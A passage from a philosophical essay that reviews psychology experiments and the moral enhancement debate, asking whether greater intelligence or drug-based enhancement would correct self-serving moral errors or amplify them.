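Deciders gave up about 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p per shock to spare a stranger. They also took longer when the shocks were for the stranger, and the most generous deciders took the longest. Crockett suggests that they may have been making moral calculations. But they may have been slower just because they cared about both the money and the stranger. People take longer over any choice between options they value about equally, and someone who cares about both will find more choices hard.

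Later experiments found the same preference, though it was not always as strong. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, people answering hypothetical questions online chose fewer shocks and less money 46% of the time when a stranger would get the shocks, and 37% of the time when they would get the shocks themselves. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (Volz, 2017) also found the preference, but people in that study were reluctant to suffer shocks so that someone else could profit. The deciders in the 2014 experiment were not especially generous in other ways, giving away only 20% of their winnings on average when they could donate to charity. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about Ruth, who takes money without causing pain, than about Fred.

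Crockett's group also tested drugs. Serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, seems to help people hold back when they expect something bad. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, a review, reports that people with lowered serotonin don't slow down as they normally would when a bad outcome is likely. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin. The volunteers, 24 of them according to NEJM Clinician, also took a placebo and atomoxetine, which acts on a different messenger. On citalopram they were more likely to condemn harmful acts in emotionally charged dilemmas, especially if they were already empathetic people. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in a bargaining game where rejecting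 an offer costs the other player money, so a stronger aversion to harm can make people less willing to punish unfairness.

The philosophers Harris and Chan worry that it could also stop people from using force when they should. They mention Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who overpowered a terrorist while others stayed in their seats. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the evidence concerns harm to innocent people, and that the other passengers stayed seated because they were afraid, not because they thought it would be wrong to stop him.

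Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, combined the drugs with real shocks. In one experiment 89 people took citalopram or a placebo, and in another 86 people took levodopa, which raises levels of the messenger dopamine, or a placebo. The researchers estimated how each person weighed pain against money. If one leaves out an adjustment for people's dislike of losses, the value of accepting Δs extra shocks for Δm extra money is

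(1 − κ)Δm − κΔs,

where κ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures aversion to harm. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit. A person breaks even at κ/(1 − κ) units of money per shock, so with money in pounds, a κ of 0.3 means about 43p per shock and a κ of 0.42 means about 72p. Each person has one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's.

Citalopram raised the price of a shock to the stranger from 44p to 73p, and the price of a shock to oneself from 35p to 60p. Over the session, people on citalopram chose 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and 30 fewer for themselves than people on the placebo did. The drug seems to have made people care more about pain in general, but not more about strangers relative to themselves. Similarly, in the 2014 experiment, people with more psychopathic traits accepted more shocks both for themselves and for others.

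The levodopa experiment comes closer to testing the effect of reduced hesitation. People on the placebo protected the stranger more than themselves. On levodopa this difference disappeared, and people chose ten more shocks for the stranger than those on the placebo did. Levodopa also reduced the extra time people took when deciding for the stranger. These effects are small. Ten shocks over 86 choices is about one more for every nine choices, and the weight people gave to the stranger's pain, taken by itself, did not fall significantly.

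It is also debatable whether levodopa made people behave worse. People who took it did not put their own pain first. They treated a stranger's pain much as they treated their own, which is how people should act if morality is impartial. The stranger still had grounds to object, because the extra caution they lost had been sparing them shocks.

The effects of the two drugs suggest that aversion to harming someone and delay in deciding are partly separate. Citalopram greatly increased people's aversion to harming the stranger but did not change how much longer they took to decide for the stranger than for themselves. Levodopa reduced that extra time but had only a small effect on how many shocks they chose. Across all the volunteers, those who slowed down more for the stranger tended to protect the stranger more, but the slowing explained only about 8% of the differences between people.

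Some restraint may involve little deliberation. According to Neuroscience News' *Automatic Decision-Making Prevents Us Harming Others*, Patricia Lockwood and colleagues found that people learning to avoid shocks for a stranger were more likely to repeat what had worked before, and less likely to work out what each act would lead to, than people learning to avoid shocks for themselves. Such a habit could prevent harm to others even when a person doesn't stop to think.

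### Not knowing how much it will hurt

Many of the deciders in the 2014 experiment said they were cautious because they knew how much pain they could take themselves but were less sure about the other person. Kappes, Nussberger and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty about the impact of social decisions increases prosocial behavior*, tested whether this kind of doubt makes people more considerate. They distinguish it from doubt about whether an act will harm anyone. For example, a man who goes to work with flu may be unsure both whether he will infect a colleague and whether that colleague is frail.

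In Kappes and colleagues' first experiment, 833 people online could take $1 and leave a stranger 10 cents, or take 85 cents and leave the stranger 85 cents. For some people, the researchers hid what the stranger would get, though they could find out for free. These people made the generous choice much less often (Cohen's d = 0.81, a large effect), although the researchers counted anyone who chose without looking as ungenerous. The researchers think not knowing gives people an excuse, because they can tell themselves probably nobody will lose out.

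Doubt about how much the money mattered to the stranger had the opposite effect. People told that the stranger might be poor, rich or somewhere in between were about as generous as people told that the stranger was poor. They were more generous than people told that the stranger was rich, and somewhat more generous than people told nothing about income. A second experiment with 1,320 people found the same pattern. In a hypothetical case about a contagious illness, people were also more willing to stay home if they read that their co-workers might be frail. Uncertainty about whether the stranger was an extrovert made no difference, and neither did a 10% chance that the stranger was poor. The effect also depended on explicitly reminding people that their own stranger might be poor.

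These experiments are especially relevant to extrapolation because they changed people's information rather than their brain chemistry. A fully informed person would know whether an act hurts anyone, so they could no longer use ignorance as an excuse. They would also know how badly it hurts. Judging by these results, knowing this would make them less generous to a rich stranger, to whom 75 cents matters little, but no less generous to a poor one. Information could therefore remove this hesitation without doing much harm.

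Feeling more certain without knowing more would be worse. One of Crockett and colleagues' explanations for the levodopa result is that dopamine reduces people's uncertainty about how others experience pain. If so, the drug made people more confident without giving them any more information. A cognitive enhancement could have the same effect if it increased people's confidence in their judgments faster than it improved their accuracy.

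### Taking a pill and changing one's mind

None of these experiments changes hesitation alone. Martinez and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that lorazepam may work by blunting empathy. All six of Koenigs's patients had impaired empathy and guilt. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* suggests that such patients endorse harm because they feel less for the victim. The effect of uncertainty that Kappes and colleagues found depended partly on their drawing attention to it.

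Crockett and colleagues (2015) ruled out more alternative explanations than most studies do. Neither drug changed people's pain thresholds, and the effect of citalopram remained after the researchers allowed for changes in mood. People had to press a key to get the more harmful option in half the choices and to avoid it in the other half, so impulsive key-pressing could not explain the results. But giving less weight to a stranger's pain could still mean less hesitation or less sympathy. The stranger gets the same shocks either way, but the difference matters for someone designing an enhancement. If the harm comes from lost sympathy, it might be safe to make people more decisive as long as they kept their sympathy.

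Even a drug that removed only hesitation would be an imperfect model of reflection. Crockett's volunteers couldn't tell whether they had taken a drug or a placebo, and nobody had given them an argument for caring less about shocks. A person's old reluctance can return once a single dose wears off, but if Fred argues himself out of his nausea, he may stay calm about killing for the rest of his life.

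If Fred reasoned away his scruples, his opinion would change too, and he might approve of someone else attacking Steve. On lorazepam he might still be appalled, since the drug barely affected what Martinez's volunteers would permit other people to do. But reasoning, unlike a pill, could also show Fred why he shouldn't kill Steve, and then he could lose his nausea without becoming more dangerous. To find out which effect of reasoning is more likely, researchers have to give people arguments and time to think.

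## Does better reasoning correct moral errors or defend them?

A person who reasons about a temptation may be looking for the truth or for an excuse, and may not know which. Ruth could spend one evening asking whether she may take her father's money and another asking how she could justify it, without noticing the difference. This section is about self-serving errors, in which people give their own interests, or their side's, more weight than other people's claims allow. If people mostly use reasoning to find excuses, reasoning better will give them better excuses, but if their reasoning mostly responds to evidence, improving it should help them see what they are doing to others.

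### Lawyers and learners

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) tells a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to sleep together once while traveling in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say it was wrong and then look for reasons. They bring up inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest that the pair suffered emotionally, although the story makes clear that they didn't. Many end up admitting that they can't explain why it was wrong.

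Haidt concludes that moral judgments usually begin as intuitions, sudden feelings of approval or disapproval that people can't trace to their source. People reason afterwards, when someone asks them for a justification, and they do it more to defend the judgment than to test it. For example, students with strong opinions about the death penalty accepted research that supported their views and criticized research that didn't.

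Haidt still thinks reasoning has some influence, mostly through other people, whose arguments can trigger new intuitions. People can also imagine themselves in someone else's place and feel sympathy. Occasionally they overrule an intuition by logic alone, mainly, Haidt expects, when the intuition is weak and they have mental capacity to spare. An enhancement would add capacity, but a strong intuition tends to persist even after the person's opinion changes. Ruth might argue herself into the theft and stay uneasy, or argue herself out of it and still want the money. Haidt is only describing how people judge, and he accepts that following intuitions can have disastrous results.

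In *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, Fine (2006) replies that reasoning can interrupt automatic judgments, and that some of these judgments may come from earlier reflection. If so, a person may be unable to explain a judgment because they did the reasoning behind it years ago.

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, argues that the emotional system learns from experience and keeps updating its picture of which options are good or bad, so intuitions shouldn't be treated as crude reflexes. According to Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Railton thinks Julie and Mark were playing Russian roulette with their relationship. It turned out well, but people who condemn them may be responding to a real risk that they can't put into words.

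In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) compares moral learning with how animals learn about space. When rats rest after exploring a maze, their brains replay the routes and even construct shortcuts they have never taken. Railton thinks people similarly simulate how their acts will affect others, and revise their expectations when those turn out wrong. They could then learn things their community doesn't teach, as Huck Finn seems to have done on the raft with Jim.

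Greene largely agrees but points out that good intuitions need representative experience and feedback that matches the values one wants to serve. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may be bad at ice fishing in Manitoba. Greene trusts moral intuitions more in everyday dealings within a group than in disputes between groups, because each group may train its members to favor its own side. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* likewise argues that philosophers who appeal to intuitions must explain why those intuitions are trustworthy, even if they come from sophisticated learning.

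Ruth gets misleading feedback because each transfer that nobody notices brings her money and no complaints. A system that learned from this experience would conclude that the transfers were harmless, and a better learner might conclude it sooner. Railton's view therefore gives grounds for optimism mainly when the people we hurt can let us know, or when we can accurately imagine their perspective without being told.

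### Looking for permission

In *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, the economist Rabin (1995) models lawyer-like reasoning mathematically. He considers someone deciding whether to do something enjoyable that may hurt others. The enjoyment is worth v, a number between 0 and 1. The act does 1 unit of harm with probability q and none otherwise.

A caring person minds the harm itself, so the act is worth v − q to her and she does it only if q is no greater than v. A rule-follower wants only the enjoyment but obeys an inner rule against acting when q is greater than v. As long as their beliefs stay fixed, the two behave identically.

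The caring person and the rule-follower behave differently once they can choose what to find out. The caring person wants all the facts, because then she can enjoy the act when it is harmless and avoid it when it isn't. The rule-follower wants permission, so if her initial estimate of the risk, q₀, is no greater than v, she already has it and stops looking. If q₀ is greater than v, she looks for evidence that will lower her estimate just enough to permit the act.

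She can't simply believe what she likes, because Rabin assumes that she draws correct conclusions from whatever she finds. This means that her possible later estimates must average out to q₀. Her best plan is to end up with an estimate of exactly v as often as possible, and to be certain of harm the rest of the time. If p is her chance of ending up at v, then

pv + (1 − p) = q₀, so p = (1 − q₀)/(1 − v).

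Suppose v is 0.5 and both people start out thinking that the risk of harm is 60%. If they can't investigate, neither acts, so nobody gets hurt. If they can freely get any evidence they like, the caring person finds out the truth and acts only in the 40% of cases where the act is harmless. The rule-follower acts 80% of the time, with a 50% risk of harm whenever she acts, so she does harm 40% of the time. She follows her rule and reads the evidence correctly, but being able to investigate has raised her chance of doing harm from zero to 40%.

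This is amplification, since the rule-follower was selfish from the start and had been harmless because she lacked suitable evidence. Rabin proves that, in general, rule-followers who are completely free to choose their evidence do at least as much harm as they would with more limited access, while caring people with the same freedom do none.

Other people can help by forcing facts on the rule-follower, as Ruth's brother might if he read their father's care bills aloud. They can also restrict what she may consider. Rabin compares two religions in which half of all beggars are held to deserve a dollar. Followers of one must go by a single crude sign of who deserves it, while followers of the other use their judgment. Those who use their judgment find grounds for keeping the dollar about four times in five. The crude sign does more good overall if it is right at least two times in three.

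People can also settle on principles before they know which ones will benefit them. Rabin cites an experiment in which volunteers negotiated a legal dispute as plaintiff or defendant. Some learned their role before reading the case and others afterwards. Disputes cost far less when people read the case before learning their role, apparently because they had already formed a fair opinion and couldn't easily change it to favor their side. Rabin remarks that people may lack "the cleverness to talk themselves out of" a principle they have already accepted, but a cognitive enhancement could give them that cleverness.

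However, the model holds only if the rule-follower doesn't notice, or doesn't mind, how she selects her evidence. If she felt as obliged to investigate fairly as to act rightly, she would behave exactly like the caring person, and better reasoning might help her notice when she is being selective. Rabin also suspects that concern for relatives is a true preference and not a rule. If Ruth's concern for her father is a true preference, she will want to know what he needs the money for. The model shows how a flaw could get worse without any error in logic, but it can't establish how many people are rule-followers.

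### Do cleverer people argue more fairly?

In the 1980s and early 1990s, David Perkins and colleagues asked people to list arguments on an issue. More intelligent people listed more arguments, but intelligence was much less related to how many they listed against their own side. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and others later studied this one-sidedness in many tasks and found it almost unrelated to intelligence.

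In an experiment published in 2008, Americans read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other Americans read the same figures about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. People above the median in intelligence were just as biased as people below it.

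Intelligence did help when the instructions told people to set their opinions aside and judge only whether a conclusion followed from its premises. More intelligent people were better at ignoring whether they believed the conclusion. They seem to be better at being impartial once they know they need to be, but no better at noticing when they need to be. Ruth gets no instruction to set her opinions aside when she opens the transfer form.

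People also tend to think they are less biased than others. West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich reported in 2012 that this "bias blind spot" was larger in people who scored higher on measures of cognitive ability, although these people were generally no less biased. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tested the link again in experiments with 653 and 404 people. The correlation was 0.20 both times, so ability accounted for about 4% of the differences between people in the size of their blind spot.

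The meaning of that correlation is unclear. In one experiment, more able people rated themselves as less biased, while in the other they rated everyone else as more biased. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the questions produce much of the blind spot. Participants read that people in general have some bias and then have to say whether the average person has it, so they may just be repeating what they were told.

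People with higher cognitive ability were less prone to three of the four cognitive biases in the second experiment, including anchoring, which is being swayed by an arbitrary number. They were no less prone to self-serving bias. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, 2021) also notes that tests of rationality correlate positively with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Clever people are therefore not more biased in general, but their advantage may be smallest where their own interests are involved.

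A stronger claim is that reasoning ability makes political bias worse. *Ideology, Motivated Reasoning, and Cognitive Reflection* (Kahan, 2013) reported that people who scored highest on a test of reflective thinking were the most likely to let ideology affect how they assessed evidence. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan et al., 2017) tested about 1,100 Americans with a small table of figures that was easy to misread. Some were told the table showed whether a skin cream worked, and others that it showed whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers read the skin-cream table more accurately. With the handgun table, they used their skill mostly when the correct answer suited their politics, so liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who weren't.

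Preregistered replications, in which researchers commit to an analysis in advance, have not confirmed that last result. Emil Persson and colleagues published one in 2021, and Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand published another in 2023 with a large sample of Americans. The replications did confirm that people's politics affect how they read figures and that numerate people read figures better, but there is no reliable evidence that numeracy increases the political bias.

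Most of this research suggests that intelligence neither reduces nor strengthens self-serving bias. But a bias of the same size can do more harm in someone who argues well. If Ruth's brother started asking questions, a cleverer Ruth would be more likely to satisfy him with her answers.

### Time to think

Reasoning ability is hard to change in a laboratory, but experimenters can easily give people less opportunity to think. In *The Duality of Virtue* (2008), Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno let volunteers choose a short, easy task or a long, tedious one, knowing that someone else would get the other, or have a computer assign the tasks at random. Most took the easy task, then rated their choice as fairer than other volunteers did when a stranger made it.

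This hypocrisy disappeared when people had to keep a string of digits in mind while giving their ratings. They then judged themselves as harshly as they judged the stranger. Their immediate reaction seems to have been that they had acted unfairly, and excusing themselves seems to have taken effort. But the experiment was small. It also didn't show that distracted people behave better, because the digits came after the choice.

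There is much more evidence about behavior. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) combined experiments that pushed people to rely on intuition, such as by hurrying or distracting them, and then gave them a chance to lie for money. When the lie hurt nobody in particular, as when the money came from the experimenters' budget, relying on intuition raised the odds of lying by about 46%, which would turn a 50% rate of lying into 59%. When the lie would cost a specific person money, relying on intuition made no significant difference, though fewer studies tested this.

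Thinking therefore seems to help most when the victims are hard to picture, like the residents who each paid $2 for the official's bad storm drain. This is compatible with the evidence on hypocrisy, because people may use a pause before acting to resist temptation, and use the time afterwards to excuse themselves if they gave in. That would still be bad for Ruth's father, because Ruth can reuse her excuse for one transfer when she considers the next.

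### People who reason about ethics for a living

*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 2014) compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other fields on matters such as voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these, the study checked what people actually did. Ethicists held stricter views on some issues but did not behave clearly better on any of them. If moral reasoning improved people, one might expect ethicists to behave unusually well.

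Sixty percent of ethicists thought it was bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of ethicists said they had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors in other fields. Reasoning may have changed the ethicists' opinions much more than what they ate.

The comparison can't show how studying ethics affected these people, because they chose the subject. Perhaps they would have behaved worse than their colleagues without studying it. The results also give little support to the fear that practice in moral argument corrupts people, since the ethicists behaved about as well as their colleagues.

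Much more capable minds could also hold moral opinions without acting on them. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that an AI far better than humans at moral reasoning might still not care about morality, just as a person could write excellent ethics papers and remain unmoved by them. Dung also reports Railton's reply that psychopaths' cognitive deficits are evidence that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. That dependence would make a brilliant amoral mind less likely to develop, but not impossible.

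Training doesn't seem to make philosophers' judgments much more stable either. In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other educated people trolley dilemmas in different orders. People's opinion of diverting the trolley depended partly on whether they had just read about pushing someone in front of it. Describing a choice about a disease in terms of lives saved or deaths also swayed them. Philosophers were as susceptible as everyone else, even if they were specialists or the researchers had asked them to pause and consider other ways of describing the case. Nobody had anything to gain from either answer, so self-interest can't explain the instability. A skilled reasoner's conclusion may depend on what came up first, as with the official who visited the flooded basement before or after the boat.

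### Where reasoning improves conduct

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos sorted volunteers into groups with higher or lower scores on an intelligence test. They had the volunteers play a game in which the same two players met for an unknown number of rounds and could each cooperate or cheat. In the long run, the higher-scoring groups cooperated much more. Groups selected for being agreeable or conscientious also cooperated more, but only for a while.

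A made-up example shows why intelligence might help here. Suppose two players earn 3 points each per round while both cooperate. A player who cheats earns 5 points in the first round, then 1 point per round because the other player stops cooperating. If there is a 75% chance of another round after each one, a game lasts four rounds on average, so a cooperator can expect 12 points and a cheat 8. If the chance is only 25%, a cooperator can expect 4 points and a cheat about 5.3. A clever selfish player would therefore cooperate when the chance is 75% and cheat when it is 25%.

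Proto and colleagues found that intelligence mattered most where cheating brought a short-term gain and a long-term loss. This is encouraging for repeated dealings between people who can retaliate, which make up much of ordinary life. It doesn't help Ruth's father, who can't respond to a theft he hasn't noticed.

Animals can't retaliate at all, which makes an experiment on meat eating interesting here. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charity. The students read an article, could watch a related video, and had a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then examined campus food receipts for 495 of them.

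Among students who had studied meat, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity. In the meat group, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, compared with 29% in the charity group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the article, the video or the discussion made the difference, so sympathy may have mattered as much as argument. Still, a brief lesson changed what people bought with their own money, in a way that benefited animals.

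Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar's *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012) describes one way such changes happen. In what they call consistency reasoning, someone notices that they judge two similar cases differently, and has to find a morally relevant difference or change one of the judgments. For example, a person who would ruin their shoes to save a child from a pond may find it hard to say why they won't give the price of the shoes to save a child abroad. The original judgments come from feelings, and the discomfort of treating like cases differently helps change them. Their account therefore combines parts of Haidt's and Railton's views.

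In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2006) imagines resenting someone who took a piece of cake he had hoped for. He reasons that the other person had as much right to it as he did, and the resentment may fade. If it doesn't and he complains, other people may correct him.

The bully would be consistent whether he pitied all six of his colleagues or none. If he thinks it over alone, he may choose whichever is easier. If the five colleagues he humiliates can argue with him, they will press him to explain why they deserve less pity than the sixth, and he will find it harder to settle on cruelty without noticing what he has done.

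### What extra intelligence leaves out

According to Haidt, whom Gibbard quotes, reasoning can be effective when people have enough time and mental capacity, want an accurate answer, and have no prior judgment to defend and no motive to please others or protect their self-image. A cognitive enhancement supplies only the time and capacity, so Ruth would still want the money and still want to think of herself as a good daughter.

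The other evidence supports a similar list of conditions. Reasoning helps when people get honest feedback, as players in a repeated game do when their partners stop cooperating, and when they face opponents with different interests. It also helps when they have little at stake, like the students who bought less meat and stood to lose only a favorite lunch. Finally, it helps when people form their opinion before they learn what is at stake, like the volunteers who read the legal case before they knew their role.

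All this evidence comes from humans, and much of it from university students, who differ from each other far less than any of them would from an extrapolated mind that could think for a thousand years or hold every relevant fact in view. A relationship that looks flat within this narrow range could slope up or down beyond it. People might make better excuses if they were somewhat cleverer but see through them if they were vastly cleverer, or vast intelligence might make it possible to justify anything.

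One of the helpful conditions would also become harder to meet as the gap in ability between a person and her critics grew. Ruth's brother can check her figures for the price of home care. If she became so much cleverer that he needed a year to follow her argument, he could no longer tell her where it went wrong, unless someone enhanced him too.

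## Would enhancing moral capacities as well prevent the harm?

Enhancing Ruth's brother would give her a better critic. Another option is to enhance Ruth's conscience along with her intellect, so that she no longer wants their father's money. Someone would have to decide which changes to her motives are improvements. Here, "flaw" still means a disposition to wrong other people, though some philosophers who write about moral enhancement would use a different standard.

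### More power for the ill-disposed

In 2008 Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement is dangerous if people don't also improve morally. It could speed up science, which would make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, and a few of the people able to build them would want to use them. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they defend the premise that harming people is easier than benefiting them. Most drivers could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, but few ever get a chance to save that many. A life also depends on many conditions, and removing one is enough to end it, while saving a life secures only one of them.

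Cognitive enhancement can increase the risk of catastrophe without making anyone more malicious. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in a million wants to cause a catastrophe. In a population of 8 billion, that is 8,000 people. If one in a thousand of them has the necessary skill, 8 people are dangerous. If cognitive enhancement raises that share to one in ten, 800 are. A moral enhancement that cured 90% of those 800 would leave 80, still ten times as many as at the start. It would have to cure 99% to bring the number back to 8, and people who want to cause a catastrophe are unlikely to volunteer for it.

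Persson and Savulescu say that cognitive enhancement makes things worse in one respect, but they don't conclude that it should stop. They say that science may have to advance quickly to find moral enhancements in time. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that delaying cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready would threaten the development of moral enhancement too.

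### Would better reasoning be enough?

The philosopher John Harris replied that people can improve morally by learning and reasoning. He thinks racism, for example, usually rests on false beliefs and reckless generalizations, so the obvious remedy is education, perhaps with some cognitive enhancement. Douglas explains in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011) that Harris objects to drugs that change emotions directly, but would not object to one that reduced xenophobia by helping people think more accurately.

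The evidence on reasoning supports Harris only in part. A class on the ethics of meat changed what students bought, but intelligence has little effect on how far people favor their own side. Persson and Savulescu add that people who know what is right may still lack the motivation to do it, and Harris himself says that we are "lamentably bad" at doing what we know we should. Persson and Savulescu give the example of a pedophile who takes hormones to lower his sex drive, which reduces the risk to children more than any cognitive enhancement would. Douglas compares racial aversion to a fear of spiders, which gradual exposure can reduce even in someone who still believes that spiders are poisonous.

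*On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* questions whether the two kinds of enhancement are separate aims, since a person needs certain moral goods to flourish cognitively. One might think, for instance, that nobody reasons really well without being honest with themselves. If so, a change that made Ruth better at inventing excuses would not count as a full cognitive enhancement, but her father would still lose the money.

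Harris's other main objection is that moral enhancement would take away people's freedom. He quotes John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans able to stand but "free to fall", and says that being able to stand is worthless without that freedom. Persson and Savulescu reply that he is wrong whether or not free choices can be fully determined. If they can be, an enhanced person who always does right is as free as a thoroughly decent person is now. If they can't be, enhancement can't fully determine what people do, so people stay free. The second half of this reply seems weak, because an enhancement might work by removing the indeterminacy.

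Douglas argues, more convincingly, that the effect on freedom depends on the kind of change. A drug that gave someone an overpowering urge to donate to charity might restrict their freedom, but one that weakened a bias would remove an obstacle to doing what they already thought right. Even a loss of freedom can be justified. A bystander who stops a murder restricts the murderer's freedom, but few people would think the bystander should have held back.

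The freedom objection applies most clearly to the "God Machine", an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks the atrocious ones. Persson and Savulescu defend it in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016). If it also blocked thefts, Ruth's father would be safe even if she wanted the money as much as ever, but she would be no better a person. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris replies that the whole debate concerns what makes something a moral enhancement. He distinguishes a change that ensures moral improvement from one that only makes people more motivated to be moral. The distinction matters for Huck Finn, who would have turned Jim in if he had been more motivated to do what he thought was right.

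### Which emotions only interfere?

Douglas defends a narrower claim than Persson and Savulescu do. He argues that a person may sometimes use a drug to weaken their own counter-moral emotions, if they choose freely and the drug has no side effects. His example is James, a judge who grew up in a racist environment and could take a drug to reduce his racial bias. James knows that his old emotional reactions still make him steer juries toward guilty verdicts and recommend harsher sentences when the defendant is African-American.

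James could test whether the emotion only interferes by comparing the sentences he has given to black and white defendants for similar crimes. He would be relying on a standard of equal treatment that he and the defendants both accept, rather than on how the emotion feels to him. Heinrich Himmler could not have used his own standard this way. As Douglas acknowledges, Himmler thought morality required him to suppress his sympathy for Jews, so he might have regarded a drug that did so as a moral enhancement. Whether an emotion seems to interfere depends on what a person already thinks morality requires.

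An emotion can also interfere in one part of a person's life and help in another. Strong sympathy for victims might bias James in court and make him generous to them at the weekend. Harris concludes that emotions would need very precise adjustment and doubts that anyone will ever have the tools for it. Douglas accepts that the tools are blunt but points out that many medical treatments are too, and that doctors respond by using them carefully. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a patient on the wrong dose often feels ill and complains, while someone who has lost a useful scruple may feel better than before.

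People have also used such tools for bad ends. In 1969 the physiologist José Delgado, who had stopped a charging bull by stimulating its brain, wrote about using the technique to create a "less cruel, happier, and better man". According to Douglas, other scientists were soon defending its use against civil rights riots, and people later used it to try to "cure" homosexuality. Douglas responds that punishing a small child for hurting others also works directly on the emotions, and that nobody has shown that most such attempts make people worse.

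Even a real improvement in one person can lead someone else to behave worse. Douglas imagines two fishermen, Jack and Jim, who agree to limit their catches. Jim is selfish, but he can tell what kind of person Jack is. If Jack is sure to overfish, Jim keeps to the limit and gets 5 units of benefit, because if he overfished too, the fish would run out and he would get only 1. But Jim overfishes if Jack is sure to keep his word, since that gets him 11 units instead of 10. With slightly different numbers, Jack's honesty would lead Jim to keep his word too, and Douglas doubts that moral enhancement would increase free-riding overall. Free-riding could still happen in Ruth's family, since a more dutiful Ruth might make it easier for her brother to do nothing.

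### A balance of capacities

Nicholas Agar is much more pessimistic. In *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015), he argues that any attempt to improve people's moral motivation significantly with drugs or genetic changes will almost inevitably make it worse. He thinks good moral judgment depends on a balance between several capacities, including empathy for a wide range of people, deeper empathy for those close to us, moral reasoning, and commitment, which is the ability to act on one's moral judgments. No pill is likely to produce better judgments directly, so an enhancer would have to strengthen particular capacities, and Agar expects it to strengthen some more than others. The person would then give too much weight to some considerations and reach mistaken conclusions.

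Agar allows that a psychopath might benefit from a normal level of empathy. For people who already have a normal level, he thinks too much is as bad as too little. He imagines a mother who steals a dialysis machine from a hospital and sells it on eBay to pay for a better education for her child. She loves her child so much that she overlooks the patients. Similarly, if Ruth wanted her father's savings for her daughter's school fees, feeling more deeply for her daughter could make her more likely to take the money.

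Drake (2016), in *Is Moral Bioenhancement Dangerous?*, makes two replies to Agar. The first is that Agar considers only deficient, normal and excessive levels of each capacity and leaves out people who are exceptionally good. Empathy varies continuously, so someone in the middle of the range could gain some without reaching the extreme. Drake's example is Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who struggled not to cry aloud while listening to victims at South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation hearings, and whose empathy extended to white guards and officers. Drake also notes that women have more empathy than men on average and, according to one study, give more to charity because of it. Raising an average man's empathy to the average woman's level would be unlikely to make him dangerous.

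These examples show that high empathy is compatible with good judgment, but not what would happen if someone raised a person's empathy and changed nothing else, as Agar imagines. Tutu had spent decades using his empathy alongside his other capacities, and people whose empathy badly distorts their judgment are less likely to chair a national commission. Men and women also differ in more than empathy, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect.

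Drake's second reply is that normal moral judgment is not such a good reference point. Suppose a parent can afford to send a child to either MIT, which costs $40,000 a year, or Penn State, which costs $30,000. Choosing Penn State would save $40,000 over four years. At $14.21 per child, that would pay to vaccinate about 2,815 children in sub-Saharan Africa against several dangerous diseases. Most people would think it normal to choose MIT, but that choice could lead to far more deaths than stealing one dialysis machine. Agar can't defend the normal balance by appealing to normal intuitions, because Persson and Savulescu are questioning those intuitions.

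I find the second reply more convincing than the first, although Drake judges by consequences and many people would not. But even if the normal balance is wrong, changing it could make things worse. Drake claims only that Agar hasn't shown moral bioenhancement to be dangerous, not that it is safe.

Agar's argument seems strongest when applied to commitment. In the earlier example, Ruth talked herself into a transfer 20 times but balked, against her own judgment, on 15 of them. If a drug for commitment cut that to 5, she would make 15 transfers instead of 5, without becoming greedier or better at arguing. The drug would triple her father's losses by strengthening something that most lists of moral capacities include.

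### Improving judgment without choosing its conclusions

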